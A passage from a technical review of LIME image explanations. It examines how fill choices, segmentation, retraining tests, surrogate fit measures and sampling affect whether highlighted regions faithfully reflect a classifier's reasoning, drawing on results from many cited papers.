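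Picard and colleagues show that the problem arises even for a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, which is easy to explain. Replacing feature i with zero changes the output by −wᵢxᵢ. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ. If a feature has a large weight and a value near zero, replacing it with zero barely changes the output, but adding noise changes it a lot. The best order for deleting features therefore depends on the deletion method.

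A comparison can also favour a method that fills hidden regions the same way the test does. *SLICE*, by Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, presents a variant of LIME that blurs hidden superpixels instead of blacking them out and drops those whose coefficients change sign between resampled fits. They tested it on Inception-v3 and ResNet50, with 50 images from each of two data sets, using insertion and deletion scores (higher is better for both). SLICE scored higher than LIME, and for a few images LIME's score was negative. A negative deletion score means that hiding the superpixels LIME marked as supporting the class raised the class's probability on average. But the test blurred hidden superpixels, as SLICE does when fitting its surrogate, whereas LIME's surrogate was fitted to blacked-out images. At least part of SLICE's lead may therefore come from using the same fill as the test.

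## How the image is cut up and what replaces the hidden parts

When a user shows a classifier only the highlighted region, something still has to fill the rest of the image, such as grey pixels. A person takes grey to mean that nothing is there, but the classifier computes its scores from grey pixels as it does from any others. Greying out the rest of the photograph therefore creates a new input, because it removes information and also adds flat areas and sharp edges that the photograph did not have.

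*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a photograph of a freight car that a ResNet-50 network gave a score of 0.832 for that class. A grey square over part of the car, covering less than 2% of the picture, lowered the score to 0.391. When LIME greyed out random superpixels that masked the background but left the car in view, the score fell to 0.003. It fell less when a program filled the same areas with plausible scenery, so the grey itself probably caused much of the drop, although the new scenery may also have restored some evidence for the class.

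### What a classifier makes of the mask

Networks often label masked images by the pattern of the mask when the images are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in the training data. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 of LIME's grey samples, made from 200 photographs. The network assigned about 20.5% of them to three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When the hidden parts were filled with generated content instead of grey, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. The 200 photographs came from the extremes of another comparison, so the percentage may differ for ordinary photographs.

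In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this effect missingness bias. They blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, and a ResNet-50 labelled the results "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. Across ImageNet, the model's predictions had little to do with the original class once a quarter of the image was black. Showing only LIME's default region hides far more, leaving perhaps five of 72 superpixels visible.

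The shape of the hidden parts matters as well as their colour. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) compared grey fill with their own method, layer masking, which keeps the hidden area out of the network's computation. They hid more and more of each image and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a larger area means the network stayed more accurate.

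| Parts | Method | Random parts first | Most important parts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16-pixel squares | grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| 16 × 16-pixel squares | layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |
| quickshift superpixels | grey | 0.463 | 0.137 |
| quickshift superpixels | layer masking | 0.551 | 0.159 |

With grey squares, hiding random parts of the image did more harm than hiding the most important ones. Scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the important squares tend to form one block. With layer masking, hiding the important parts did more harm, as expected if most errors came from lost evidence. Quickshift superpixels, LIME's default, gave this same order even with grey, so results for square patches may exaggerate the problem for ordinary LIME.

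That caveat applies to the most worrying result in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, whose main experiments used square patches. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed little more than random ones would. The researchers also masked the top patches to see how quickly the label changed, and LIME's explanation of the ResNet did no better than a random explanation or one made for a different network. The masks used in this test could change the label whichever patches they covered, so the result doesn't prove that LIME's ranking was random.

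### Other colours, blur and noise

One remedy is to choose a better fill. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes fills ranging from a mean value to inpainting, in which a program generates the missing content.

Simple colour fills can all fail on the same image. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, explained a photograph that a network had labelled "band-aid". They tried eight fills: black, the superpixel's own mean colour, the mean colour of the whole image, and five others based on neighbouring superpixels, the image border or the superpixels' colours. None of the eight explanations ranked the band-aid first, although the network's gradients suggested that it influenced the prediction. According to Lindl and colleagues, such fills fail because the replacement colour may be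 close to the original, so that hiding the patch changes little, or because the outline may reveal what was there.

Blurring leaves even more of the hidden part recognisable. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in different ways, and tested whether an Inception-v3 network could still identify the bird. Its accuracy fell from 92.3% on the originals to 26.4% with blurring, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated background and 4.4% with random noise. In a separate set of 2,000 photographs, blurring the *entire* image left an average score of 0.32 for the original class. If a user blurs the highlighted region and the label stays, the classifier may have recognised the blurred object, so the test doesn't show that the region was unnecessary.

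Noise removed the most evidence in the bird experiment but gives the least natural picture. A fill has to remove the old evidence without adding any of its own, and a fill that does one may not do the other. Balasubramanian and Feizi found cases where a black fill added evidence for the wrong class. When the bird was blacked out, their network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee-eater as a kite or a vulture.

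### Generated fill

Agarwal and Nguyen's remedy, LIME-G, replaces LIME's grey with content from DeepFill, a network trained to complete photographs. In tests on 2,000 images from each of two data sets, it reduced the deletion area (lower is better) from LIME's 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet, where a random ranking scored 0.208, and from 0.192 to 0.158 on Places365, a set of scenes. This is good evidence for generated fill because the test replaced pixels with a constant value, which should have favoured ordinary LIME.

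LIME-G barely improved on LIME on the saliency metric, scoring 0.116 against 0.119 on ImageNet, where lower is better. This test crops the smallest rectangle around the highlighted area and enlarges it to full size. The result is better when the crop is small and the classifier still gives it a high score. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that the two methods often pick the same superpixels. LIME-G was more consistent between random seeds overall, but LIME was more consistent on birds and medium-sized objects.

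Generated fill is better for testing whether a region is necessary than whether it is sufficient. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed birds from 50 photographs, DeepFill completed the background convincingly. But when they kept only the bird and had DeepFill generate the background, it added feathers and beaks around the bird. Testing a highlighted region on its own requires this second kind of fill, which can add evidence for the class being tested.

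*Inpainting Insights* uses a newer generator, LaMa, in a variant of LIME called LILI. LILI ranked the band-aid first where all eight simple fills had failed. Its altered images were also much closer to real photographs by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a network computes for two sets of images. The distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME with its default mean colours and 56.5 for a reimplementation of LIME-G. So images filled in by an older generator can be less realistic, by this measure, than images filled in with flat colour.

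LaMa is good enough at filling gaps that it can restore the object a mask was meant to remove. In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips but left thin traces of them at its edge, and LaMa rebuilt the fruit from those traces. When the mask was widened, LaMa generated background instead, and the classifier's score fell sharply. Lindl and colleagues added this widening to LILI as a setting, but a wider mask also hides part of the neighbouring superpixels.

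LILI's best setting did modestly better than LIME on the saliency metric, averaging −1.816 against −1.625 over 100 images (lower is better). For crops of equal size, that difference means a class score about a fifth higher. LIME was the most stable over ten runs, with an agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. Agarwal and Nguyen found the opposite for LIME-G, perhaps because they compared it with grey fill, while Lindl and colleagues compared it with mean colours. Generated content also depends on which other superpixels are hidden, whereas a mean colour is the same every time.

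A more basic objection is that the most plausible replacement for a hidden region may be what the user removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout masked. A good generator will probably draw another snout, so the classifier's score will hardly change and the snout will appear unimportant.

### The same problem in text

Deleting words from a text often produces broken sentences, though it leaves no coloured hole as masking part of an image can. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on classifiers for three tasks. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26.

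Pham and colleagues also examined a method called input marginalization, which replaces a word with suggestions from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. If x is the text and x_w is the text with word w in the gap, the effect of removing the original word is

f(x) − Σ_w p(w) · f(x_w)

where p(w) is the probability that BERT gives to w. The original word is one of the suggestions, and for that word f(x_w) = f(x). If its probability is p, the removal can therefore lower the score by at most 1 − p. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Removing "hot" could lower the classifier's score by no more than 0.0003, even if the classifier relied on that word alone. Pham and colleagues measured the effect in log-odds, and the word stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's last layer three times.

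This is the same problem as with the dog's snout. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time in the three data sets, so the problem is common.

LIME hides many words at once. Using BERT to replace them slightly improved LIME's word rankings in tests that retrain the classifier, but did not bring the rankings closer to the words that people had marked as important. Pham and colleagues avoided ordinary deletion scores for this comparison because of the same-fill bias that also affected the SLICE test. Input marginalization ranked first when the test replaced words using BERT and last when the test deleted them.

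### Keeping hidden parts out of the computation

Some networks don't need a fill. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, each tagged with its position, so a program can drop the hidden patches from the set. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were dropped this way. In the test that masked the top patches, LIME's explanation of this network clearly beat a random one. Dropping patches keeps the explanation from depending on a fill colour, but it can't follow an object's outline because it removes whole patches.

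Layer masking applies the idea to convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of values. Before each layer, it discards the values in the hidden area and pads the edge of the visible area with averages of nearby visible values, so that the network doesn't detect an artificial edge. A position in the next layer counts as visible if it draws on at least one visible position. At the end, the network averages only the visible positions. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 with layer masking still classified over 70% of ImageNet images correctly when random squares hid half of each image.

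They also tested whether the shape of the mask reveals the class, since a black hole shaped like sunglasses is a strong hint. They hid each object along its exact outline, then cut the same mask into four pieces and moved each to the opposite corner. Layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the object-shaped masks and the highest with the rearranged ones, so it depended least on the outline. With black or grey fill, the network could still identify sunglasses or obelisks from their outlines. A user who hides such an object and sees that the label stays the same could wrongly conclude that the object was not needed.

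To test LIME, Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 superpixels with the highest coefficients in each of 512 images. If the explanation is good, hiding these superpixels should greatly reduce accuracy. With quickshift segmentation, accuracy fell to 57% when LIME had used black fill and 35% when it had used grey. It fell furthest, to 23%, when LIME had used layer masking, even though the test itself used grey.

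Both methods need access to the network's internals, so using them means LIME no longer works with every classifier. Layer masking also changes how the network processes an image, although its weights stay the same. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a lighter correction that leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear adjustment to its raw class scores. This reduced the bias in the paper's experiments, but the paper warns that some kinds of model may be harder to correct. The adjusted scores also come from the classifier and the correction together, rather than from the classifier alone.

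### Retraining on masked data

Masked images may mislead a classifier because they are unfamiliar, and one remedy is to train it on them. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and colleagues, ranks the parts of every image and replaces the top-ranked share with a fixed value in both the training and test sets. It then trains a new network on the modified images. A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to indicate a better ranking.

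Pham and colleagues applied ROAR to a classifier of film-review sentences that was right 92.6% of the time. After they deleted a random 10% of the words and retrained it, accuracy was 89.2%. When they instead deleted the 10% that mattered most according to a simple one-word-at-a-time test, accuracy was 74.6%. Unfamiliar input can't easily explain that gap, because each new classifier had trained on texts with the same kind of deletion. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) also supports retraining, because a similar test on images without it gave trends that differed between network designs.

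Balasubramanian and Feizi raise the main objection, which is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose the original wolf detector relied on snow. If ROAR removes the snow, the new network can learn to recognise the wolf's face and stay accurate. The snow would then score as unimportant, although the original network depended on it. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the data rather than what one trained network used.

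The mask can also leak the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a class C, a mask M and a masked image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is the information in the visible content, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third, which is subtracted, is the information the mask would add to what the masked image already provides. If the network can read the mask's outline perfectly from the image, the third term is zero and all the information in the mask's shape counts towards the score.

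The paper's remedy, ROAD, fills hidden pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings so that the outline is hard to detect. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring or otherwise smoothing an explanation can change its ROAR score without adding information about the model, a problem that ROAD does not solve.

Training with random masks avoids the leak because the mask has no connection to the class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes one such method, Eval-X, which hides each pixel with a probability of 50% during training. Jain and colleagues randomly removed half the patches while training a ResNet, and its predictions became much steadier under masking. If a developer deploys that same network, the objection about a different model no longer applies either. Some sensitivity to outlines may remain, as Balasubramanian and Feizi found for sunglasses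 and megaliths in a network trained with grey patches.

Shah and Sheppard's retraining experiment has the same main weakness as ROAR, but it mostly avoids the leak from the mask because they tested the new network on whole, unmasked photographs.

### One photograph, several explanations

*A study in LIME*, a blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, shows how strongly segmentation affects LIME's result. Inception-v3 labelled a photograph of a lime "lemon", with a score of 0.7. The author segmented the photograph in several ways and ran LIME on each version, and the highlighted regions differed substantially. The author asks which explanation is correct and notes that no theoretical guarantee covers the segmentation.

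Explanations from different segmentations could all be correct, since each coefficient describes the effect of hiding one particular patch, and each segmentation creates different patches. But the ranking can reverse even when the classifier simply adds up the contributions of the regions. Suppose an object adds 0.50 to a score and a strip of background adds 0.05. If the object is one patch, it ranks first. If the segmentation cuts the object into 20 equal pieces and leaves the strip whole, each piece gets a coefficient of 0.025, so the strip ranks first. The five highest-ranked patches, which are the strip and four pieces of the object, then contribute only 0.15 of the total 0.55. They may easily fail the sufficiency test because the patches are too small.

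Patches that are too large cause the opposite problem. If one patch contains both an object that raises the score by 0.50 and some background that lowers it by 0.20, the patch's coefficient is 0.30. LIME then highlights the background along with the object, and the user can't tell that the two have opposite effects.

Automatic methods often produce patches that mix an object with its surroundings, because they group pixels by colour and position. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) give the examples of a partly hidden car, a skin lesion and a zebra, whose stripes confuse the segmentation. Their program lets the user outline an object and then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no patch crosses the outline. The result then depends on what the user already thinks is worth outlining.

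### Which segmentation works best

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. Their score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, in percent. With LIME's regression, replacing a square grid with SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, raised the average score from 15.0 to 17.4, with about 49 patches each. Keeping SLIC but replacing LIME's formula with that of SHAP, RISE or an older method gave averages between 17.1 and 18.0. So the segmentation mattered more than the formula that turns the classifier's outputs into weights.

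The number of samples mattered more than either. With coin-flip sampling, LIME's average score rose from 6.8 with 50 samples to 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. A user who compares segmentations with too few samples may mostly be comparing noise. These scores also depend on the fill, as the previous section explained.

For scanned documents, the choice of patches affects whether LIME produces the same explanation when it is run again. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* repeated each explanation with new random samples and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement.

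| Patches | Agreement between runs | Surrogate R² |
|---|---|---|
| quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Part of this advantage comes from having fewer patches, because the same number of samples then gives a better estimate of each coefficient. But having few patches isn't enough. Adding the rest of the page to the text boxes as one large patch lowered the insertion area from 0.76 to 0.18 and raised the deletion area from 0.03 to 0.36, both much worse.

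The same study shows how segmentation can hide a shortcut. Many documents in the data set carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier research found that classifiers rely on them. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was in the top five for only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with the surrounding background. The comparison somewhat favors text boxes, since the researchers selected the 15 documents using the text-box results, but such a large drop in rank would still mislead anyone checking for shortcuts.

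In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) report even larger differences for a malaria detector. They compared LIME's top patch with the area people had marked as the parasite in 85 images of infected cells. The overlap was 0.52 with default quickshift, 0.89 with tuned quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. However, they had tuned the methods to maximise this overlap, and agreement with people is not evidence of faithfulness. If the detector had relied on a stain elsewhere in the image, a faithful explanation would have had low overlap. A later section covers tests where the correct answer is known.

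More recent methods cut images into recognisable objects. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) replaces LIME's superpixels with segments from Segment Anything, a segmentation model, and arranges them in a hierarchy so that an object can be split into its parts. These segments should mix object and background less, but they may make the mask problem worse, because a hole that follows an object's outline reveals more about the object than a hole in the shape of an irregular superpixel. The segmentation and the fill therefore have to be chosen together.

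### Is it the mask or missing evidence?

If a classifier no longer predicts "dog" when shown only the highlighted region of a dog photograph, the simplest check is to repeat the test with several fills, such as black, mean colour, noise and generated content. If "dog" scores 0.38, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.40, and "cat" scores highest each time, the region probably lacks the evidence to distinguish the two. If "dog" scores 0.02 on black but 0.60 on the mean colour, the black fill is more likely the cause. The earlier check on a fully hidden image also needs to be repeated for each fill.

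The new label is another clue to why the prediction changed. "Cat" is a reasonable mistake for part of a dog, whereas "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze" suggests that the model is responding to the mask.

Consistent failure across fills is inconclusive, because every fill leaves the same outline, and eight fills failed on the band-aid photograph. The user can vary the outline by widening the visible area slightly, or avoid masking by cropping a rectangle around the region and enlarging it, though this changes the object's size and may include some background. The user can also place the region on other photographs, as Anchors does for images according to Hryniewska and colleagues. This requires several backgrounds, since any one of them may contain evidence for another class. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids these problems by using artificial images of birds from which a wing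 or a beak can be removed cleanly, which isn't possible with an ordinary photograph.

Comparing the highlighted region with random patches also helps. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses random masks as a control because a drop in the score reflects both the lost information and the effect of showing the model an unfamiliar image. The random patches should resemble the highlighted ones in size and arrangement, since scattered squares damage the image more than a single block does. If the highlighted region scores no better than random regions with one fill but much better with another, the first fill is hiding a real difference.

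The user can restore the hidden patches in order of their coefficients. If the score rises roughly in line with the coefficients, the highlighted region lacked evidence. If the score stays near zero and then jumps when the user restores patches with near-zero coefficients, the mask is a plausible cause of the low score, although an interaction between patches could produce the same jump. Repeating the sequence with another fill helps separate the two, because only an interaction between patches should persist.

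These choices give a user many chances to find a result they like. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to settings can greatly alter how explanation methods score, and it recommends ranking the methods across many settings. Someone testing a single explanation can similarly choose the fills before running the test and report the result for each one.

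## How well the surrogate fits the classifier, and where

Once the user has chosen the patches and the fill, LIME's surrogate depends entirely on the altered copies and the classifier's scores for them. A surrogate can match the classifier closely on those copies and still be badly wrong about the original photograph, the highlighted region alone, or the photograph without that region. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it covers.

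### Measuring the fit

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the disagreement between a surrogate g and a classifier f by their average squared gap,

D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

where X is an input drawn from a stated distribution. That distribution need not be the one that supplied the samples for the fit.

Most papers report R² instead. Over a chosen set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it is

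R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the classifier's mean score on the same inputs. A surrogate that always returns this mean gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. Burger's "skill" is a more general version that replaces f̄ with any reference forecast.

To see how much the choice of inputs matters, suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.90 when at least 60 of a photograph's 72 superpixels are visible, and 0.05 otherwise. Coin flips almost never leave 60 superpixels visible, so of LIME's 1,000 images, only the untouched photograph scores 0.90. With the default settings, the fit comes out roughly like this:

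| Input | Superpixels visible | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 72 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Inverse | 67 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Typical copy | 36 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Region alone | 5 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The weighted mean squared error over the 1,000 images is about 0.001, because the surrogate is nearly right about 999 of them. But its predictions for the original photograph and the inverse are off by about 0.75. R² is about 0.13, so here it shows the poor fit more clearly than the raw error does.

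R² can also be too high when it is computed on the same copies used to fit the surrogate. An unpenalised linear fit with 72 coefficients and 100 copies averages an R² of about 0.73 even if the scores are pure noise. With 1,000 copies, it drops to about 0.07. LIME's ridge penalty reduces this effect, but it is safer to compute R² on fresh copies and then check the original, the region and the inverse individually.

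### What the coefficients settle on

The difference between two mean scores, which earlier sections used to interpret a coefficient, is exact only for many copies and a very wide kernel. For any kernel width, Garreau and Mardaoui show that, without the ridge penalty, superpixel j's coefficient approaches

β_j = (1/c) · (σ₁·E[π f] + σ₂·E[π z_j f] + σ₃·Σ_{k≠j} E[π z_k f])

Here π is a copy's weight, z_j is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over random copies. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel width. The classifier therefore affects the explanation only through weighted averages of its scores.

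Explanations are therefore linear in the model. If a classifier averages the scores of two networks, its explanation's coefficients are the averages of theirs, apart from sampling noise and a small effect of the penalty. Labels don't combine this way. Suppose one network gives a region 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cat, and the other gives it 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for fox. Neither labels the region "dog", but their average does, with 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cat and fox.

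Garreau and Mardaoui also prove a bound on how many copies are enough to get close to the limit. The bound is proportional to d⁷·exp(4/ν²), for d superpixels and kernel width ν. For 72 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, this factor is about 6 × 10⁴⁰. In practice the coefficients settle much faster, and those for simple shape detectors were close to the predicted values with 1,000 copies. The bound therefore proves that the limit exists but isn't useful for choosing a sample size.

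For a classifier that is linear in the pixel values, the limit is simple:

β_j = Σ λ_u · (ξ_u − ξ̄_u), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

where λ_u is the classifier's weight for the pixel, ξ_u is the pixel's value and ξ̄_u is the value of the fill. The kernel width drops out. If λ_u is the same throughout a patch and the fill is the patch's mean colour, the coefficient is zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Default LIME therefore can't detect that such a classifier relies on a patch's average brightness, however many copies it uses. This is the same blind spot as in the sepia example.

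Deep networks aren't linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui approximate them by replacing λ_u with the network's gradient, averaged along a straight path from the photograph to its filled version. For each patch, the formula then gives the sum of its *integrated gradients*, an existing explanation method that needs access to the network's gradients.

They compared the two methods' top five patches by dividing the number of shared patches by the number of distinct patches across both sets. On small CIFAR-10 images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for the deepest network they trained. On ImageNet photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for Inception-v3, where random choice would give about 0.05. The two methods therefore typically share two or three of their top five patches on these larger networks. The relation fails for models that aren't smooth, such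 as random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Agreement between the methods also doesn't prove that either is faithful.

### Why few samples lie near the original

A coin flip decides whether each superpixel is hidden, so about half of them are hidden in nearly every copy. The visible share varies less between copies as the number of superpixels grows. With d superpixels, its standard deviation is 0.5/√d, which is 7.1 percentage points for 50 superpixels and 3.5 for 200.

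LIME's ranking of superpixels can be unreliable when the classifier fails on half-hidden images. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) took a photograph that a network labelled "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%, cut it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, and ran LIME ten times on each version. With 50 superpixels, the network's scores for the partly hidden copies varied enough for some superpixels to stand out. As the number rose, the scores became more similar and LIME's coefficients became small and nearly uniform. LIME still returns five top superpixels in such a case, but their lead over the others may be mostly noise.

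Their remedy is stratified sampling. For each copy, the program draws a number q evenly between 0 and 1 and shows each superpixel with probability q. Every possible count of visible superpixels is then equally likely, so the sample includes nearly complete and nearly empty images. To correct for drawing these rare images too often, the program multiplies the weight of a copy with i of its k superpixels visible by

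(k + 1) · C(k, i) / 2ᵏ

Rashid and colleagues tested this on 150 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 copies per run. Compared with coin flips, the copies' scores covered a much wider range, the coefficients differed more from one another, and R² was higher on average. Where coin flips already gave enough variation, the two methods produced similar explanations.

The correction makes these gains harder to interpret. With 72 superpixels, it multiplies the weight of a copy showing 67 of them by about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the images near the original have almost no influence on the fit. The corrected regression is meant to estimate the same coefficients as ordinary LIME, but it concentrates the weight on fewer copies. By a standard estimate, 1,000 stratified copies are only as informative as about 200 ordinary ones. The added noise could itself make the coefficients differ more, and could raise R² if R²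 is computed on the copies used in the fit. Rashid and colleagues mention but did not test a version that gives every number of visible superpixels equal weight, which would change what the coefficients measure.

*GLIME* (2023) addresses a related problem with narrow kernels, which give most of LIME's samples tiny weights and so let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. One version of GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so that it draws mostly images close to the original, and reaches the same limit as LIME with far fewer samples. Tiny weights are less of a problem with the public image code's default kernel, which gives most samples weights around 0.5.

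Using copies closer to the original changes what the coefficients measure. An earlier section described two classifiers, one that outputs 1 when A and B are both present and one that outputs 1 when either is. For each classifier, the table gives the coefficients of A and B for three choices of copies, with equal weights and no penalty.

| Copies in the fit | Needs A and B | Needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
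| The original, and the original with one part hidden | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| All four combinations | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The blank image, and the blank image with one part shown | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The surrogates in the first and last rows match the classifier perfectly on their own copies. Near the original, the coefficients measure whether the classifier needs each part, so two parts that can replace each other both get zero. Near the blank image, they measure whether a part is enough on its own. LIME's coin-flip sampling produces a mixture of the two. A more local surrogate may therefore be less informative for a user who wants to know whether the highlighted region is enough, even if the surrogate has a higher R².

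### A good average can hide a poor fit at the input

Burger measured how a surrogate's fit changes with distance from the input it explains. The test data were two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, and the classifier was a small neural network. Burger picked 50 points where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, fitted a surrogate around each using 3,000 random points, and scored it on another 4,500.

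| Distance from the explained point | Share of scored inputs | Squared disagreement | Skill against a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| all | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall figure looks good because most of the scored points lie far from each explained point, and the surrogate did well on those. At the explained points, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

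These surrogates were logistic regressions that Burger fitted directly, not LIME explanations. The points also lay on the boundary between the two classes, where the network's output is likely to change quickly, so the numbers don't measure LIME's error on a typical photograph. But for any local surrogate, the overall error is a weighted average of the errors in each area, so an area with 4% of the samples has little effect on it.

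Burger's last experiment did use LIME's own fitting procedure. A random forest predicted income from six features in the Adult census data, and LIME explained its output for 250 people. Burger changed how the samples were drawn and scored each surrogate on the 50 people in held-out data most similar to the person whose prediction was being explained. The last column shows how often the largest coefficient belonged to a different feature than in the first row.

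| Samples | Squared disagreement | Top feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Real records similar to the person's | 0.00642 | – |
| The same, drawn again | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |
| LIME's default sampling | 0.01718 | 90.0% |

Shuffling the columns changed the top feature for up to a fifth of the people, but it hardly affected the fit. Part of the reason may be that some features overlap. The data include both marital status and relationship, and most people listed as a husband or wife are also listed as married. If two features always had the same value, weight could be moved from one to the other without changing any of the surrogate's outputs, so surrogates that fit equally well could rank the features differently. The image code switches superpixels on and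 off independently, so it avoids this problem.

LIME's default sampling fitted worse than the other procedures and usually gave a different top feature. Burger warns against blaming one cause, since the default differs from the other procedures in several ways, including how widely it spreads the samples. An outlier detector flagged 36% of LIME's default samples as unusual, compared with 10% of real held-out records. The scoring also favoured the other procedures, because they drew on people similar to those in the test.

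A surrogate fitted to widely spread samples can give weight to a feature that has no local effect. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tests LIME on a piecewise linear model in which one variable determines which of the others the model uses. LIME gave a non-zero coefficient to a variable that the model ignored for the inputs being explained. Such a coefficient may be correct as an average over a wide neighbourhood, but it is misleading as a description of the individual prediction. The coefficients also changed noticeably when the kernel width changed slightly.

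### When repeated runs disagree

A second run of LIME on the same photograph uses different random copies and can highlight different patches. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) show three runs that visibly disagree on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog. They used only 100 copies, about the most their computer could process in 20 seconds. In their tests, agreement was very low below about 200 copies and rose quickly with more.

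Their method, BayLIME, combines the samples with a prior estimate of each coefficient, for example from Grad-CAM or from explanations of similar inputs. For a single standardised numerical feature and equal sample weights w, the result is

coefficient = [λ / (λ + αwn)] · μ₀ + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] · b

where μ₀ is the prior estimate, b is the estimate from n samples, λ is how many samples the prior counts for, and α measures how little the data scatter around a linear fit. The prior is the same in every run, so giving it more weight makes the runs agree more. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME.

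BayLIME with Grad-CAM as the prior also had better average insertion and deletion scores than LIME, mainly with 100 to 400 copies, and the difference shrank as the number of copies grew. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make the explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, since a program that always highlighted the centre of the picture would produce identical explanations on every run.

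SLICE, the variant of LIME that an earlier section described, targets coefficients that change sign. In one photograph of an Egyptian cat, some patches were among the five most positive in one run and negative in another. SLICE resamples its perturbed copies 10,000 times, fits a surrogate to each resample, and estimates the probability p that a patch's coefficient is positive. It then computes the sign entropy,

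H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if both signs are equally likely. It removes patches with H above 0 and repeats the procedure on the rest. Bora and colleagues ran each method 20 times per image, and SLICE was much more consistent than LIME or BayLIME.

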